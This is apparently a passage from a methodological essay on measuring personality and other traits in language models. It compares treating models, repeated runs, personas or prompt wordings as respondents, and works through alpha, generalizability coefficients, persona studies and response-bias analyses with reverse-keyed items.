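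The choice of respondent unit matters even to someone who wants to compare specific models. Suppose the hospital has narrowed its options to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5. Their Guardedness scores in Contreras's data are about 4.3, 4.5 and 4.4 out of 5. The scale's alpha of 0.936 means that it separates the 25 models well, but it also implies a standard error of measurement of about 0.12 points. Differences as small as those between these three models could easily come from the choice of items, so the scale can't reliably rank them.

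## One model as a single respondent, with no population

Once the hospital has chosen one model, the other 24 no longer matter to it. It wants to know how guarded this model is under the system prompt it will use, and how much the result would change if someone repeated the test. Researchers who treat a model as a single respondent ask this kind of question. Peereboom and colleagues left open whether a model is more like a population or an individual. These researchers treat it as an individual, so a fixed model with a fixed prompt is one case, and its runs are repeated measurements of that case.

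### The argument for a single case

Because a true score is an average over repeated testing, Lord and Novick needed a distribution of possible scores for each person. Testing a real person repeatedly can't supply this distribution, because people remember their answers, learn and get tired. Lord and Novick therefore borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. A researcher asks Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks him again. After many rounds, the share of favourable answers estimates the probability that he will answer favourably.

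With a language model, this procedure is routine. A new call has no memory of the previous one, so 100 calls with the same prompt and settings are 100 draws from the same distribution, as long as the model doesn't change. Researchers can therefore estimate the true score and the scatter around it from one model, whereas with people they usually have to infer the size of the error from a group.

On this view, a researcher who counts runs as respondents has mislabelled the data. Differences between runs are error, so an alpha near zero from repeated runs is not evidence against the questionnaire or the model.

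A factor structure found in a population may not apply to an individual member. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argued that a statistical model of differences between people need not describe any one of them. Suppose 70 per cent of people at the same level of intelligence answer an item correctly. Each of them might have a 0.70 chance of getting it right, or 70 per cent might always get it right and the others never. Testing each person once gives the same data in both cases, but with a language model we can distinguish the two by calling it repeatedly with the same item.

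Borsboom and colleagues also cite simulations in which each person followed a different factor model, with one factor, two factors, or more. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between people very well, even when most individuals had a different structure. By the same reasoning, the five scales that Contreras found across 25 language models might describe how those models differ without describing how any one of them produces its answers.

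Conversely, if a trait is highly stable, they expect a person's repeated answers to be almost independent of one another, as in the earlier example of the extraverted person who took the HEXACO-60 401 times. They don't think this holds for all traits. Moods, for example, might vary within one person along the same dimension on which people differ from one another. They think researchers have to find this out for each trait, and the question seems just as open for language models.

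### What researchers compute from one model

Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* treats reruns as retests of one model, not as new respondents. The researcher gives the complete questionnaire in several independent sessions, then reports the mean and standard deviation for a scale or the frequency of each answer for a single item. The researcher can set the number of runs with a precision rule, such as stopping when the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is within ±0.2 points on a five-point scale. If a model's scale mean has a standard deviation of 0.24 between runs, as in the earlier invented example, about nine runs are enough.

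Lin also recommends repeating the questionnaire with reworded prompts that keep the same meaning. If a trivial change, such as relabelling the options from letters to numbers, substantially alters the results, the questionnaire is measuring features of the prompt.

Agreement between runs is even simpler to calculate. It is the probability that two independent runs give the same answer to an item, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the item's options. For the earlier "I am talkative" example, agreement is 33 per cent at temperature 1 and 61 per cent at temperature 0.5. Agreement therefore reflects the increase in repeatability, while alpha does not.

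*Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) gave each model the questionnaires 100 times at the lowest temperature setting and reported the coefficient of variation. This measure depends on which end of the scale counts as high. On a scale from 1 to 5, a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.4 give 10 per cent. Reversing the scoring changes the mean to 2, so the same answers give 20 per cent. Reporting the standard deviation alone avoids this problem, because reversing the scoring doesn't change it.

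Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether items written for the same trait receive similar scores, which neither rerun agreement nor the standard deviation shows. They tested eight open models separately, using the PVQ-40, which has 40 items on ten values such as benevolence and power, and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Each model answered every item with the options in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

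Their first statistic, *eta-squared* (η²), is the share of the variance in item scores that the items' constructs explain. Suppose one model scores 4, 4 and 5 on three extraversion items and 2, 1 and 2 on three neuroticism items. The squared deviations from the overall mean of 3 add up to 12, and the difference between the two trait means accounts for 10.67 of that, so η² is 0.89. If the trait labels were assigned to the six items at random, the expected η² would be (2 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.20.

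To compute their second statistic, *within-model variance* (WMV), the researcher rescales all the model's item scores to a total variance of 1, then takes the average variance among the items of one construct. WMV is 0.14 in the example and would be about 1 with random labels. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Values: η² | Values: WMV | Personality: η² | Personality: WMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
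| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.715 | 0.380 | 0.733 | 0.320 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.601 | 0.533 | 0.787 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.323 | 0.803 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.510 | 0.577 | 0.146 | 0.990 |
| Average of eight models | 0.526 | 0.603 | 0.492 | 0.592 |
| Expected by chance | 0.231 | about 1 | 0.093 | about 1 |

GPT-OSS-120B gave similar scores to items about the same value, but showed little consistency across items about the same personality trait. An alpha computed across the eight models would have hidden this difference because it gives one number for the whole group.

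These statistics are not a version of alpha for one respondent, however. Differences between the average scores of items don't affect alpha, but they lower η² when the items belong to the same construct. For example, most people will agree less with "I am always the first to dance" than with "I enjoy parties", and this doesn't lower alpha if the same people score relatively high on both. The same difference in one model's answers lowers η².

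Song and colleagues also scored the models by the probabilities the models assigned to prepared replies to everyday user queries. On this measure, η² was no higher than chance. They attribute much of the consistency on questionnaires to wording that makes the target trait easy to recognize. A high η² on a questionnaire is therefore not enough to show that a model has a disposition that also affects ordinary conversations.

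### Whether agreement separates anything

A model that answers 3 to every item is perfectly consistent, and its scores have a standard deviation of zero, but its answers may not depend on what the items ask. A critic can therefore object that consistency within one model never shows whether a scale distinguishes one respondent from another, which is what a reliability coefficient is meant to assess.

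The objection holds for agreement alone, but a single case still allows some useful comparisons. The hospital could set a minimum Guardedness score of 4 and test whether its model's average is above it. This requires the average and its margin of error, but no other models. A higher alpha wouldn't show whether a score of 4 goes with cautious behaviour, because that is a question of validity.

A researcher can also test whether the questionnaire distinguishes between constructs in one model's answers. The model that always answers 3 fails this test because its item scores have no variance, which leaves η² undefined. A model that answers at random also fails, with an η² near chance level. An η² of 0.715 means that the questionnaire did distinguish between constructs for the model with that score.

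But a high η² doesn't show that the profile is specific to that model. If every model rates items about kindness highly and items about power low, each can have a high η² even though the questionnaire doesn't distinguish between the models. This could happen in practice, because Song and colleagues found that the questionnaire profiles tended to favour socially desirable constructs.

In *Machine individuality*, Wulff (2026) split the variance in models' repeated ratings of words into four parts: the rating that models share for a word, a model's general tendency to rate high or low, its particular reaction to that word, and a residual. The particular reactions accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, more than a statistical null model would produce. This figure can't be calculated from one model's repeated ratings, because they don't show which of its reactions other models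 share.

The single-case approach is enough to describe one model's level and profile under one prompt, but it can't support a claim that the model is more extraverted than another or that its score would stay about the same under a new wording.

### Crossing models, personas and wordings

Generalizability theory lets researchers keep the idea that runs are repeated measurements while adding the comparisons that a single case lacks. It calls each kind of condition that varies, such as the wording or the items, a *facet*. The researcher proceeds in four steps:

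1. Have every model answer every item with every persona and every wording, and repeat each combination several times. This is a *crossed* design.
2. Estimate a *variance component* for each source of differences, including combinations. The model-by-persona component, for instance, is large if some models portray certain personas differently from other models.
3. Name the object of measurement, such as the models or the personas.
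4. Divide the variance of that object by the same variance plus the error that remains after averaging over the other facets.

In the first step, repeated runs make it possible to separate the highest-order interaction from pure error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which applies the theory to automated essay scoring, could not separate its four-way interaction from pure error because its 14,400 scores included only one for each combination of person, task and two parts of the scoring system. Runs are not a crossed facet, because each run belongs to a single combination of model, persona and wording.

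Here is an invented set of components for items on a five-point scale. It leaves out interactions between three or more facets to keep the formulas short.

| Source | Symbol | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Models | V_m | 0.10 |
| Personas | V_p | 0.60 |
| Model × persona | V_mp | 0.08 |
| Model × wording | V_mw | 0.06 |
| Persona × wording | V_pw | 0.02 |
| Model × item | V_mi | 0.10 |
| Persona × item | V_pi | 0.10 |
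| Drift of a whole run | V_r | 0.02 |
| Fresh noise on each item | V_e | 0.40 |

Let n_m, n_p, n_w and n_i be the numbers of models, personas, wordings and items, and n_r the number of runs for each combination. If the models are the objects of measurement, the coefficient is

G(models) = V_m / [V_m + V_mp/n_p + V_mw/n_w + V_mi/n_i + V_r/(n_p n_w n_r) + V_e/(n_p n_w n_r n_i)]

If the personas are the objects, it is

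G(personas) = V_p / [V_p + V_mp/n_m + V_pw/n_w + V_pi/n_i + V_r/(n_m n_w n_r) + V_e/(n_m n_w n_r n_i)]

The same data supply both coefficients. The model-by-persona variance counts as error in each, because it changes the ranking of models from one persona to the next and the ranking of personas from one model to the next. With ten items, the components above give these results:

| Design | G(models) | G(personas) |
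|---|---|---|
| One run, with one wording and one level of the other unit | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 50 runs, all with that same combination | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 50 runs, spread over five wordings and ten levels of the other unit | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The "other unit" is the persona when researchers rank models, and the model when they rank personas. Repeating one prompt fifty times improves the coefficient for models only slightly, because the repeats don't average out differences between personas or wordings. Spreading the same number of runs over more conditions raises the coefficient from 0.32 to 0.76.

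Both formulas give *relative* coefficients, which concern the ranking of the objects. An *absolute* coefficient concerns their actual scores, so it also counts effects that shift all the scores together as error. In the example with one persona, adding the persona variance of 0.60 to the error would reduce the coefficient for models from 0.32 to 0.11, and the other shared effects would reduce it further.

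The result also depends on which conditions the researcher wants to generalize over. If the hospital will always use the same persona, it can treat the persona as *fixed*. The model-by-persona variance then becomes part of what the hospital wants to measure, and the coefficient for one run rises from 0.32 to (0.10 + 0.08)/0.31 = 0.58, but the hospital can make claims only about models playing that persona.

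For a typical study, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, prompt variants and repetitions as random samples, whose contribution to error shrinks with averaging. It treats the model and the temperature as fixed choices, and recommends reporting how the result changes with them. Prompt variants count as random only if they keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the scoring the same. A reworded instruction could therefore count as random, unlike a switch from five answer options to seven, which changes the answer format.

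The object of measurement can also be a model's profile across outcomes, rather than its overall level. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) studies such profiles by crossing models with five instruments for measuring preferences. It divides the three-way variance between model, instrument and outcome by the sum of that variance and the model-by-outcome variance. A value near 1 means that the profile is specific to the pairing of model and instrument, so it would change with another instrument. Researchers could apply the same ratio to questionnaires to test whether one model's profile stays similar when the method changes.

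Personas or prompts can also be the objects of measurement. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, gives a coefficient for prompts with the same structure as the one for personas above. The coefficient is meant to show whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. However, the paper's reported variance components come from a simpler analysis that treats each pairing of model and prompt as one unit, so they can't separate differences between prompts from differences between models.

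In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) crossed five personas with five equivalent versions of each of four prompt components: the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the symbols for the answer options. They compared distributions of answers instead of estimating variance components. For a substantial share of items, the equivalent versions accounted for more of the explained variation than the personas did. Such items would separate personas poorly under a new wording, even if repeated runs with one wording agreed perfectly. The 13 models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive to these prompt changes.

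### What the components look like in real data

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applied the theory to probes, which read a property from a model's internal activity. When models were the objects of measurement, differences between models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance. The coefficient for one *wrapper* (the text around the test items) and one sample of items was 0.018. The interaction between models and wrappers was 13.4 times as large as the one between models and items, so adding wrappers would raise the coefficient much more than adding items.

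The paper also shows that misdescribing the design can inflate the coefficient. Its 36 wrappers combined six versions of one part with six versions of another. The coefficient for the full design was 0.629 when computed as if the 36 wrappers were independent, but 0.257 when computed with the six-by-six structure taken into account. A researcher who combines five instructions with five postambles should expect the same problem, because the 25 resulting prompts contain only five versions of each part.

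Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used both models and prompts as facets. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, with several prompting strategies. They compared each rating with a *value-added measure*, an estimate of how much more the teacher's students learned than expected. They put both on a standard scale, squared the difference, and decomposed the variance of these squared errors.

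The choice of model accounted for a median of 7 per cent of the variance, the choice of prompt for 2 per cent, and their interaction for another 2 per cent. The interaction of model, aspect and transcript accounted for 19 per cent, and that of model, prompt and transcript for 14 per cent, so which model made the larger error depended heavily on the lesson. Hardy and Kim conclude that switching models or prompts is unlikely to improve the ratings reliably.

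The coefficient can still be high when the variance component is small. Computed from their median shares, the coefficient for ranking models by error would be about 0.10 with one prompt, one aspect and one transcript, and about 0.84 with three prompts, all seven aspects and 100 transcripts. A large study could therefore identify the models with the smallest average errors, even though choosing one of them would make little difference to the error on any single lesson.

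These components are uncertain. The share due to prompts has a median of 2 per cent, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 58 per cent. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated that differences between models accounted for 4 per cent of the variance in one outcome and 49 per cent in another. It describes these figures as indicative because it had only six models.

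## Does variation created by a prompt belong to the model?

In most persona studies, the differences between respondents would mostly disappear without the persona descriptions. Researchers disagree about whether a coefficient computed from those differences reflects a property of the model or only of the descriptions.

On one view, the ability to produce a coherent character on request is a property of the model. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, finds that many reliability studies treat a single model as a population of responses and use diverse prompts to elicit them. Reliability then shows whether a questionnaire measures something consistently within that model. Defenders of this view can point to the persona study by Serapio-García and colleagues. The same prompts gave very high alphas for Flan-PaLM 540B and alphas near zero for Llama 2 7B, so the prompts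 alone can't explain the difference.

On the other view, the researcher wrote the variance into the prompts and then measured it. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026), which relates the language of simulated people to their questionnaire scores, says it used personas "to maximise response variability". It gave half of its personas no symptoms, 20 per cent depression, 20 per cent anxiety and 10 per cent stress, and calls these proportions indicative. If the depressed personas scored higher than all the others by a fixed amount, raising their share from 20 to 50 per cent would increase the variance from this difference by more than half, with no change to the model.

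Schwager and colleagues explain why the two contributions are hard to separate. A questionnaire is normally separate from the person answering it, but a language model's prompt both contains the questions and defines who is answering, and the model responds to all of it at once.

### The same inventory with a grid and with personas

The most direct evidence comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, who compared a parameter grid with persona prompts on the Big Five Inventory. Their grid produced 27 respondents per model by combining three temperatures, three seeds and three system prompts: an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant." and "Respond to instructions." The persona design used 30 short descriptions from PersonaHub, a collection of synthetic characters, with one seed and a temperature of 0.2.

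They calculated alpha within each model and then averaged the results. The last column of the table gives the values they used for comparison, which come from 711 American students.

| Trait | Grid, mean alpha | Grid, median alpha | Personas, mean alpha | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
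| Neuroticism | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Openness | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that reliability "degrades" with the grid and that personas stabilize the models' descriptions of themselves. The persona averages are close to the human ones. But GPT-4o Mini's nearly constant answers lower the grid averages, as discussed earlier, and the typical model did better, with grid medians for Neuroticism and Openness slightly above the students' values.

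The paper doesn't give medians for the personas, so the fairest comparison leaves GPT-4o Mini out of both designs. Average alpha then ranges from 0.86 to 0.94 for the personas and, in the paper's table, from 0.63 to 0.80 for the grid. The paper's text gives different grid averages, but the personas have the higher alpha for every trait with either set.

The results for GPT-4o Mini are also some evidence for the first view. The averages with and without this model imply that its alpha with personas was about 0.86 for Extraversion, close to zero for Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Neuroticism, and negative for Openness. It received the same 30 descriptions as the other ten models, so varied descriptions are not enough to produce consistent answers. The model also has to change its answers to related items together.

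### What the extra spread explains

The grid may have had lower alphas simply because it produced less variance. Kocielnik and colleagues report how much the scores varied within each model and how well they correlated when the same condition appeared in two separate conversations.

| Trait | SD, grid | SD, personas | Repeat correlation, grid | Repeat correlation, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
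| Openness | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Extraversion | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

These figures allow a rough test. Suppose that personas add only shared variance and leave the error in a scale score unchanged. Alpha with personas would then be

alpha(personas) = 1 − (1 − alpha(grid)) × (SD(grid) / SD(personas))²

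For Openness, leaving out GPT-4o Mini, the formula gives 1 − 0.20 × (0.209/0.361)² = 0.93. The observed alpha is 0.94, so the extra spread is enough to explain the whole increase. For the other four traits, the formula predicts alphas of 0.75 to 0.83, but the observed values are 0.86 to 0.91, so extra spread explains between a quarter and a little over half of those increases.

The rest of the increase requires the persona runs to have roughly half as much error as the grid, and their lower temperature is a likely reason. The calculation is approximate, since it combines averages over models and the standard deviations include GPT-4o Mini. But it suggests that "degrades" is the wrong word. The grid respondents differed less from one another and answered more randomly, and neither fact shows that the questionnaire worked worse.

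Personas did not raise alpha on every scale. Kocielnik and colleagues also used three-item scales of *intention*, which measure what the model means to do in a particular task, such as a card game. The average alpha for intention was 0.71 with the grid and also with the personas. The standard deviation rose from 0.51 to 0.63 on a seven-point scale, but the increase was not statistically significant. If the items had shared all of the added variance, alpha would have risen to about 0.81.

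The grid already produced repeatable differences in intention, with a correlation of 0.53 between conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues think this is because the three system prompts changed the models' attitudes to the tasks. The items also covered opposing policies, such as playing cautiously or seeking gains, and a model that prefers the same policy in every conversation would also raise the correlation.

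### When the same persona answers again

Neither side of the disagreement fully explains the repeat correlations. If the persona descriptions produced the variance in Conscientiousness, a persona that scored high in one conversation should score high in the next. The correlation between conversations was only 0.06, yet the average alpha was 0.82, the same as for the students.

The most likely explanation is drift within a conversation, because Kocielnik and colleagues presented all 44 items in a single block. Most of the variance in Conscientiousness would then come from neither the researchers' descriptions nor a stable trait of the model.

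The same explanation fits the grid, where the repeat correlations for all five traits were at most 0.10. At least for this inventory, the grid's 27 combinations of settings seem to have been mainly 27 repeated runs.

Openness is different, because the same persona tended to receive a similar score in both conversations. The persona descriptions don't state levels of Openness. They include a TV set designer, a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians, and a potter who constantly experiments with new techniques. Kocielnik and colleagues chose the descriptions from a pool of 500 to have as little vocabulary in common as possible, without measuring the personas' personalities.

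A few descriptions, like the potter's, give strong hints about Openness. For many others, the model must have used its own associations between occupations and personality. The researchers varied the occupations, and the model turned that variation into differences in Openness. It makes sense to credit the model with these associations, even though the scores would differ much less without the descriptions.

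This is a weaker claim than saying that the model itself varies in Openness. For most of the models, the average profile across the five traits was similar whether the researchers used the grid or the personas. A model's average can therefore be fairly stable while the variation around it depends on the prompts.

### How the chosen personas fix the shares of variance

The researcher has more influence when the persona descriptions state the characteristics the questionnaire measures. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to be adults with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The high-level prompt describes someone who frequently loses focus, makes careless mistakes and feels restless. A fourth condition had no persona. Each persona prompt had three versions, and each model completed 50 runs with every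 version.

In each run, the model described a typical working day and then answered a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues divided the variance in 3,473 scores among four sources. The persona accounted for 92.3 per cent, the choice of model for 0.3 per cent and the wording of the persona for 0.5 per cent. The residual variance was 6.8 per cent, which they interpret as fluctuation between conversations.

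They conclude that the models give stable self-reports and that this holds across models. The small standard deviations within conditions support the first conclusion, especially the 1.5 points for the low-level persona and 2.6 for the high-level one. The percentages are weaker evidence because they depend on how far apart the researchers placed the personas.

The average scores were 1.2 for the low level, 14.7 with no persona, 18.5 for the moderate level and 29.0 for the high level. Combining these averages with the standard deviations and sample sizes gives a persona share of about 93 per cent, close to the published figure. The next table applies the same calculation to pairs of conditions from the study, with equal numbers of runs in each.

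| Conditions included | Share of variance due to persona |
|---|---|
| Low and high | 98% |
| All four, as in the study | 93% |
| Moderate and high | 71% |
| No persona and moderate | 17% |

Each model's answers are the same in every row. With the last pair, almost none of the variance in the same conversations would have seemed to come from personas. The residual share depends just as much on the chosen levels, so 6.8 per cent is not an independent measure of stability.

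The 0.3 per cent share for models is similarly misleading. With no persona, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 7.9 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 17.9. The published averages and standard deviations imply that differences between models accounted for about 53 per cent of the variance in this condition. Adding personas that range from almost no symptoms to severe ones makes these differences look negligible.

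The analysis also attributes a shift to the model only if it applies to every persona. Of the seven models, Claude had the highest average with no persona but the lowest with the moderate persona. Such changes in rank are interactions between model and persona. The statistical model has no term for them, so they count mostly as residual variance. The residual therefore includes stable differences in how models interpret a persona, as well as fluctuation between conversations.

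The wording share of 0.5 per cent measures a single effect across all personas, so it doesn't capture a similar reversal in the effect of wording. For the moderate persona, a description in ordinary sentences, with symptoms occurring "sometimes", gave an average of 21.1. A version with ratings out of seven, which described the symptoms as "mild", gave 15.1. For the high-level persona, the version with ratings gave the higher score, 30.1 compared with 28.2.

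Models can account for much more of the variance when the personas are less extreme on the measured trait. Kocielnik and colleagues used the PersonaHub descriptions and estimated from ranks that differences between models explained 28 to 42 per cent of the variance in Big Five scores. The two studies also used different questionnaires and models, so the personas may not be the only reason for the larger share.

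A researcher can still use this design to compare models by giving every model the same personas. If one model has a higher alpha than another, or separates the low and high levels more clearly, the descriptions can't be the only cause. But each alpha still describes the combination of model and persona set.

### Whether the differences carry over to behaviour

A model can answer an ADHD questionnaire consistently by using the persona description in its prompt. Testing personas on tasks that the prompt doesn't mention would show whether they differ in more than their questionnaire answers. If they did, the case for treating each persona as a respondent with its own characteristics would be stronger, although the test would not show who created the differences.

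Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues took a step in this direction by having three language models rate the descriptions of a working day without access to the persona prompts. The ratings averaged 0.35 for the low level, 15.6 for the moderate level and 20.0 for the high level. Five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with the models' ratings. The personas therefore affected the written descriptions as well as the questionnaire answers.

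This effect weakened in longer conversations. In a separate experiment, the models talked to a neutral partner for 18 turns. Between turns 6 and 18, questionnaire scores for the high-level persona hardly changed, while the observers' ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The low-level persona stayed near zero, so a large difference remained.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues caution that the topic may have drifted away from situations where symptoms would show, or that the raters may have judged longer texts differently. Whatever the cause, the stable questionnaire scores didn't reflect the decline, so an alpha or a retest correlation based on them wouldn't either.

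Tasks that require choices are a harder test than writing in character, which is still close to what the prompt asks for. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models either default prompts or prompts with words describing an agreeable character, then tested how well each measure identified the runs that had used the agreeable persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had used the persona by roughly 40 to 80, depending on the persona's wording.

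The same increase in sycophancy, measured by how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a conflicting opinion, multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.4. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with a persona high in self-regulation, which clearly raised the matching questionnaire score but had no significant effect on risk-taking in a card game.

These results suggest that persona prompts can change a model's description of itself without changing its choices much. The models may still have behaved like people with those traits, because the link between traits and behaviour is often weak in people too. Kocielnik and colleagues note that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20 in humans.

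Kocielnik and colleagues therefore used their intention scales, which predict human behaviour better. They put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations and compared the grid with the personas. Personas made self-reports more repeatable in 75 per cent of model-task combinations. The table shows the average correlations between self-reports and behaviour within each model. The honesty row uses the models' attitude to the task instead of their intention.

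| Task | Grid | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way to another opinion | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Implicit bias | −0.66 | −0.63 |

If the personas had given the models stable characters that guided both answers and choices, the correlations should have risen towards clearly positive values. Only the correlation for giving way rose noticeably, and it stayed close to zero. For implicit bias, a higher stated intention to avoid bias went with more biased choices in both designs. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had clearly positive correlations using personas, and both had higher correlations using the grid.

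This is good evidence against using persona-based questionnaire scores to predict such choices. It is weaker evidence about whether models can sustain a character, because the descriptions had little to do with the tasks. Being a TV set designer or a racing driver doesn't indicate whether someone would give way on a moral dilemma, though a racing driver might reasonably take more risks. People with these occupations would also differ in ways the descriptions don't mention.

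A better test would describe each persona through past conduct that implies a behaviour without naming the trait or the task. One persona might have repeatedly refused to change an unpopular decision at work, and another might have given in each time. The researcher would give each persona a questionnaire in one conversation and the moral dilemmas in another, repeat both several times, and correlate the personas' average scores on the two within each model.

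People with histories similar to the personas' could complete the same questionnaire and task to show how strongly scores should be related to behavior. If a model reproduced that relationship, its persona scores would be useful for predicting how it plays those characters. They would still not predict how the model behaves without a persona, which a researcher would have to test separately.

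## Do consistent answers show a trait or a habit of responding?

A persona that agrees with both "I am talkative" and "I enjoy parties" may be portraying an extravert, or it may agree with almost anything. If other personas disagree with both statements, alpha will be high in either case, because it measures only how closely answers to the items vary together across personas.

Every respondent unit has a rival explanation of this kind. When runs share one conversation, earlier answers may influence later ones. In a parameter grid, temperature may shift the average answers. With personas, the model may reduce each description to a stereotype and answer every item from it. When models are the respondents, the main rival explanation is *response bias*, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content.

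A retest can't distinguish a trait from a stable response bias, because the bias recurs each time and counts as part of the true score. A high coefficient therefore isn't a mistake, and the dispute is about whether the scores measure the trait they are named after.

### Comparing ordinary and reverse-keyed items

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested this for differences between models. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and to 10 proprietary ones, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Each model counted as one respondent, had no persona, and received each item in a separate call at temperature 0. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people. The inventory suits this test because 40 to 60 per cent of the items for each trait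 are reverse-keyed.

They describe the answer of respondent i to item j, before any reverse-scoring, as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait level, b_i is the respondent's response bias and ε_ij is noise. The key k_j is +1 for an ordinary, or *forward-keyed*, item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves

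forward mean = θ_i + b_i

reverse mean = 2m − θ_i + b_i

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 averages 4.5 on the forward items and 2.5 on the reverse-keyed ones. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction. Across respondents, therefore,

Cov(forward mean, reverse mean) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the two averages correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive.

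| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

If trait and bias are independent and noise is negligible, a correlation of ρ means that bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of their combined variance. This share is 81 to 90 per cent for the models and 9 to 16 per cent for the people.

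Five of the models answered every item with the same number, but the correlations stay between +0.55 and +0.74 when those models are excluded. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either, because no correlation changed by more than 0.08 when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation.

Some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so the bias isn't simply the human habit of saying yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found little yes-saying when he asked five models questions about legal texts. He concluded that in English they lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing, but his counts fit a tendency to disagree better. All five models rejected a label more often when the question suggested it than when they were given a neutral choice between two labels. They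 did this both by answering "no" to "Do you agree?" and by answering "yes" to "Do you disagree?". However, these were classification tasks, and German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

### How the mix of keys changes alpha

After reverse-scoring, the covariance between two items is Var(θ) + Var(b) if they have the same key and Var(θ) − Var(b) if they have opposite keys, where θ is the trait and b is the response bias. Bias therefore raises alpha on a scale whose items all have the same key and lowers it on a balanced scale.

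Suppose two groups answer ten items, and each item has a noise variance of 0.40. In the bias-led group, trait variance is 0.05 and bias variance is 0.25. In the trait-led group, these two values are swapped.

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Alpha, trait-led group | Alpha, bias-led group | Trait's share of total-score variance, bias-led group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 28% |
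| 5 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 56% |

Without reverse-keyed items, alpha doesn't distinguish the groups. The last column shows that in the bias-led group, the balanced scale gives the best measure of the trait even though it has by far the lowest alpha. The bias cancels out of the total score but still adds to the item variances, which lowers alpha.

Meyer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 29 instruments: the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 measures of risk preference that 1,507 people had already completed. The risk measures include questionnaires and choices between gambles. In a choice task, the equivalent of reverse-keying is to label the risky option A in some problems and B in others, so that a respondent who always picks B doesn't look like a risk-taker.

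Across instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 for the models, but only −0.41 for people. For the models, that average was 0.61 where all or nearly all items were keyed in the same direction, and the alphas ran from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average fell to about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52.

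The pattern held across ten ways of asking the questions, including with earlier items left in the context and with the answer options reversed (−0.83 to −0.95). The comparison isn't controlled, because the instruments differ in content as well as keying, and the models' bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality scales. But the pattern was much weaker in people who answered the same instruments, so content is unlikely to explain most of it.

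One-directional scales also let a researcher change a model's profile by choosing which way the items are keyed. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on extraversion if all the items are forward-keyed and 2 if all are reverse-keyed. Contreras's high alphas across 25 models came from one-directional scales, so they could reflect a habit of responding rather than a trait.

### What a large bias share leaves open

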